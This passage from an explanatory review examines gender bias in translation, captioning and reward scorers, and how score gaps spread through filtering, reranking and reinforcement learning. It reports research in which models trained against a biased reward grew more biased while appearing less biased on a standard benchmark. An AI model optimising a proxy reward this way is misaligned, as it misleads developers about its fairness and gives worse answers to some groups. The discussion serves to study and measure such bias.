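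One possible reason for poor transfer is that a group signal is much easier to detect in a matched pair than in realistic text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) studies simple classifiers that detect bias in a language model's internal representations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the classifiers scored 1.0 on counterfactual pairs and only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

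Other studies do find transfer. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases in pretrained models carry over to prompted tasks when the same measure is used for both, and attributes some earlier negative results to mismatched measures. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with stronger links in some studies of prompting and summarisation. A paired test of a scorer is therefore more likely to be informative if it uses the same task, prompt and kind of text as the real application.

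### How a small gap can decide an outcome

The effect of a gap on a filter depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off. Suppose texts about men and women are equally good, but the scorer gives men an extra 0.02. Their average scores are 0.81 and 0.79, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. These are the shares that pass:

| Cut-off | Texts about men | Texts about women |
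|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| 0.80 | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.6% | 1.4% |

At a cut-off of 0.70, the score gap hardly matters. At 0.80, it creates a difference of 16 percentage points in pass rates. At 0.90, the difference is only about 2 points, but a text about a man is 2.6 times as likely to pass as one about a woman. The translation filter tested by Zaranis and colleagues had a difference of 12 points, similar to the result at 0.80.

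When a scorer chooses between candidates, a gap in scores matters most if the candidates are nearly tied. Suppose a masculine and a feminine translation are equally good on average, and the scorer adds 0.02 to the masculine one. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.10, the masculine version scores higher 58% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it scores higher 98% of the time. The extra 0.02 has no effect on the choice if every candidate is masculine.

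This may help explain why the CometKiwi model with the larger paired gap did less harm as a reranker in Zaranis and colleagues' experiment. Error rates on sources that specify gender matched the reranking results better. On those sources, the smaller model, which increased the excess of masculine forms, made relatively more errors when the source was feminine, and the larger model made relatively fewer. With only two scorers, this could easily be a coincidence.

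Reranking also improved the translations. With the smaller model, the average quality score from a version of COMET rose from 86.7 to 87.7 against feminine references and from 88.5 to 89.4 against masculine ones. The difference between the scores stayed at about 1.7 points. A developer who looked only at quality would see a clear improvement and might miss the small increase in masculine forms.

### Choosing between image captioning systems

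Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, traced a bias in CLIPScore from a controlled test to model selection and training. CLIPScore scores a caption by how well it matches an image. Their dataset has 92,049 images of men and women with various professions, activities and objects. Each image has a correct caption, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and a wrong one that changes only the gender.

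The two captions should get different scores, so Qiu and colleagues measured how often CLIPScore preferred the correct one. They called a concept, such as "dentist", biased if this accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women. They found that 54.86% of the concepts were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For example, CLIPScore was more accurate on images of women for "makeup artist" and "necklace", and on images of men for "miner" and "basketball".

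Five word-matching metrics were guaranteed to show no bias, because each reference contained the correct gender word and so always matched the correct caption better.

Qiu and colleagues then tested whether CLIPScore could identify the better of two captioning systems. One was FIBER, an existing model that got the person's gender wrong in 6.3% of the images. The other was a corrected version, made by swapping "man" and "woman" wherever FIBER had used the wrong word. CLIPScore gave both versions an average of 66.2, and scored the original FIBER captions higher in 53.7% of cases. On COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the original scored 76.3 and the corrected version 76.2. CIDEr, a word-matching metric, gave the corrected version 147.0 and the original 132.2.

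The corrected captions were better by construction, so this result is good evidence that a biased scorer can fail at model selection. FIBER may tend to make mistakes on the same images as CLIPScore, such as those that go against a stereotype. If so, CLIPScore's accuracy over all images would overstate its ability to detect FIBER's errors. CLIPScore did better on images involving objects, where it scored the corrected version higher 60.3% of the time.

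### Training with a biased scorer

Qiu and colleagues also trained FIBER with reinforcement learning, using CLIPScore as the reward. On their own dataset, the average CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, while the rate of gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. The increase in gender errors is statistically significant but amounts to only one extra error per 200 captions. The share of concepts on which FIBER's gender errors differed significantly between men and women rose from 58.6% to 61.3%.

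On COCO, the error rate rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Training with CIDEr reduced it to 1.2%, and combining the two metrics gave 1.3%. The rates are in the expected order, since CIDEr directly rewards the correct gender word, but each difference is too small to be convincing on its own.

Demir and colleagues found clearer effects with a reward model. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that never mentioned people, so it started with little demographic bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, using Skywork's scores as the reward. The model became more helpful, but race and gender increasingly affected its yes-or-no decisions. It also became less accurate on questions where the right answer was to treat two groups equally.

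Three LLM judges also rated the models' longer answers on four criteria: keeping the advice the same, assuming the same ability, using the same tone and avoiding unnecessary comments about the person's group. The model trained with ordinary GRPO did worst on all four compared with models trained by four alternative methods. This problem did not show up on BBQ, a popular multiple-choice bias test, where the same model scored as less biased after GRPO than before.

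The alternative methods used the same reward model and reached similar overall reward with less bias. The extra bias from ordinary GRPO was therefore not necessary for better answers. But none of the runs used an unbiased reward model, so we can't tell how much of the increase in bias came from Skywork's scoring.

GRPO can also magnify a small gap, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose eight responses to a prompt receive an extra 0.02 for wording that fits a stereotype, and eight others don't. If the 16 responses are otherwise tied, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the training signals are about +1 and −1. If differences in quality raise the standard deviation to 0.50, the stereotyped wording contributes about +0.02 and −0.02 to the signals. We can't predict from the paired gap alone which case will occur.

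### When pairs become a training target

A developer can use paired candidates to train a scorer as well as to test it. *BERTScore is Unfair* does this by inserting small trainable modules, called adapters, into a metric's language model and leaving the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues made about 400,000 training examples by swapping gendered words in existing sentences, with references that used neutral words such as "person". Training minimised the squared difference between the scores of the two versions:

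Loss = [S(original, reference) − S(swapped, reference)]²

A second loss, calculated on about 400,000 ordinary sentence pairs, encouraged the metric to keep its original scores. These are the results on the 396 gender pairs from the main test:

| Metric and language model | Average absolute gap before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, BERT-base | 29.97 | 10.46 |
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 8.73 | 4.21 |
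| BERTScore, BERT-large | 4.39 | 2.69 |
| BARTScore, BART-base | 3.67 | 2.35 |

BLEURT's correlation with human ratings of translations also rose, from 0.766 to 0.807. The training sentences came mainly from other datasets, so the metrics had not simply memorised the test pairs. But the training and test pairs had the same form, with one gendered word changed and a neutral reference. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new sentences of this kind, but they are much weaker evidence about names, implied gender or other sensitive attributes. BLEURT's remaining gap was larger than BERTScore's original gap with the same language model.

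The rescaling also makes the result harder to interpret, because if the adapters widened the range of a metric's scores, the reported gap would shrink even if the raw gap stayed the same.

More seriously, a metric could reduce the loss to zero by ignoring the difference between "he" and "she". It would then miss wrong pronouns when the reference specifies a person's gender. The second loss discourages this, but such a metric could still correlate well with human ratings, because the choice of pronoun affects the accuracy of few translations in an ordinary sample. The trained metric should therefore also be tested on pairs that deserve different scores. A similar problem arose when Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier to equalise the scores within every pair, and it then missed some toxic comments.

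Some evidence suggests that the test measures more than familiarity with swapped pairs. Sun and colleagues also replaced BERT-large with a version that other researchers had trained with more dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This training used no swapped pairs, but BERTScore's gender gap fell from 4.39 to 2.98, and MoverScore's from 6.68 to 3.43. A version trained on text with swapped gender words reduced the gaps further, to 2.09 and 1.86.

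Demir and colleagues give an example of training that improved results on short tests more than it improved open-ended answers. One of their methods, Response Matching, trains a model to give each possible next word the same probability under both versions of a prompt. It performed well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much less well on longer answers. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, the model described an "Inclusion Champion" who ensures that women's voices are heard. It described a male executive as someone who aligns change with business strategy and manages risk. The two answers began similarly and then diverged, so a test of a single word or choice would probably miss the difference.

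None of the methods completely stopped bias from increasing during training. A developer who trains on pairs should therefore keep a different kind of test for the final evaluation, preferably one that uses new wording, new signals of group membership and the real task.

### Harms that pairs miss

A scorer can treat two groups equally on average and still judge one of them less accurately. Suppose it gives these scores to answers about a man and a woman:

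| Answer | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.77 | +0.03 |
| Bad | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.03 |

The average gap is zero, but the good answer leads by 0.10 for the man and only 0.04 for the woman. If wording adds random variation to these leads with a standard deviation of 0.05, the scorer will score the good answer higher 98% of the time for men and 79% for women. A developer using the scorer to choose training data would end up with worse answers about women.

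In this problem, the scorer fails when choosing between two candidates from the same group, so comparing a man with a woman can't directly reveal it. The tester needs a good and a bad answer for each group, and can then compare the scorer's accuracy across groups. Qiu and colleagues' caption test works this way, as does the test that found lower accuracy on texts translated into African American Language. The tester can also calculate the scorer's correlation with human ratings separately for each group, although the human ratings may be biased too.

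Some other harms also need different tests:

| Possible harm | Why a paired test can miss it | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer marks down experiences or styles of writing that are more common in one group | Only the sensitive term changes | Compare scores for real texts by people from each group, matched on independent quality ratings |
| The system being scored rarely mentions one group | The tester supplies both candidates | Count how often each group appears before and after filtering or reranking |
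| A small preference grows during training | The test covers fixed texts at one moment | Train with and without the scorer and compare the outputs at several stages |

A trial on real data can show whether outcomes differ between groups, but not necessarily why. If a filter keeps fewer translations about women, those translations may have been worse, or the scorer may have scored good ones too low. Editing the sensitive term in a sample of the rejected translations and scoring them again can help separate these explanations. If many translations about women pass once "she" becomes "he", and few about men pass after the reverse edit, the scorer probably causes part of the difference.
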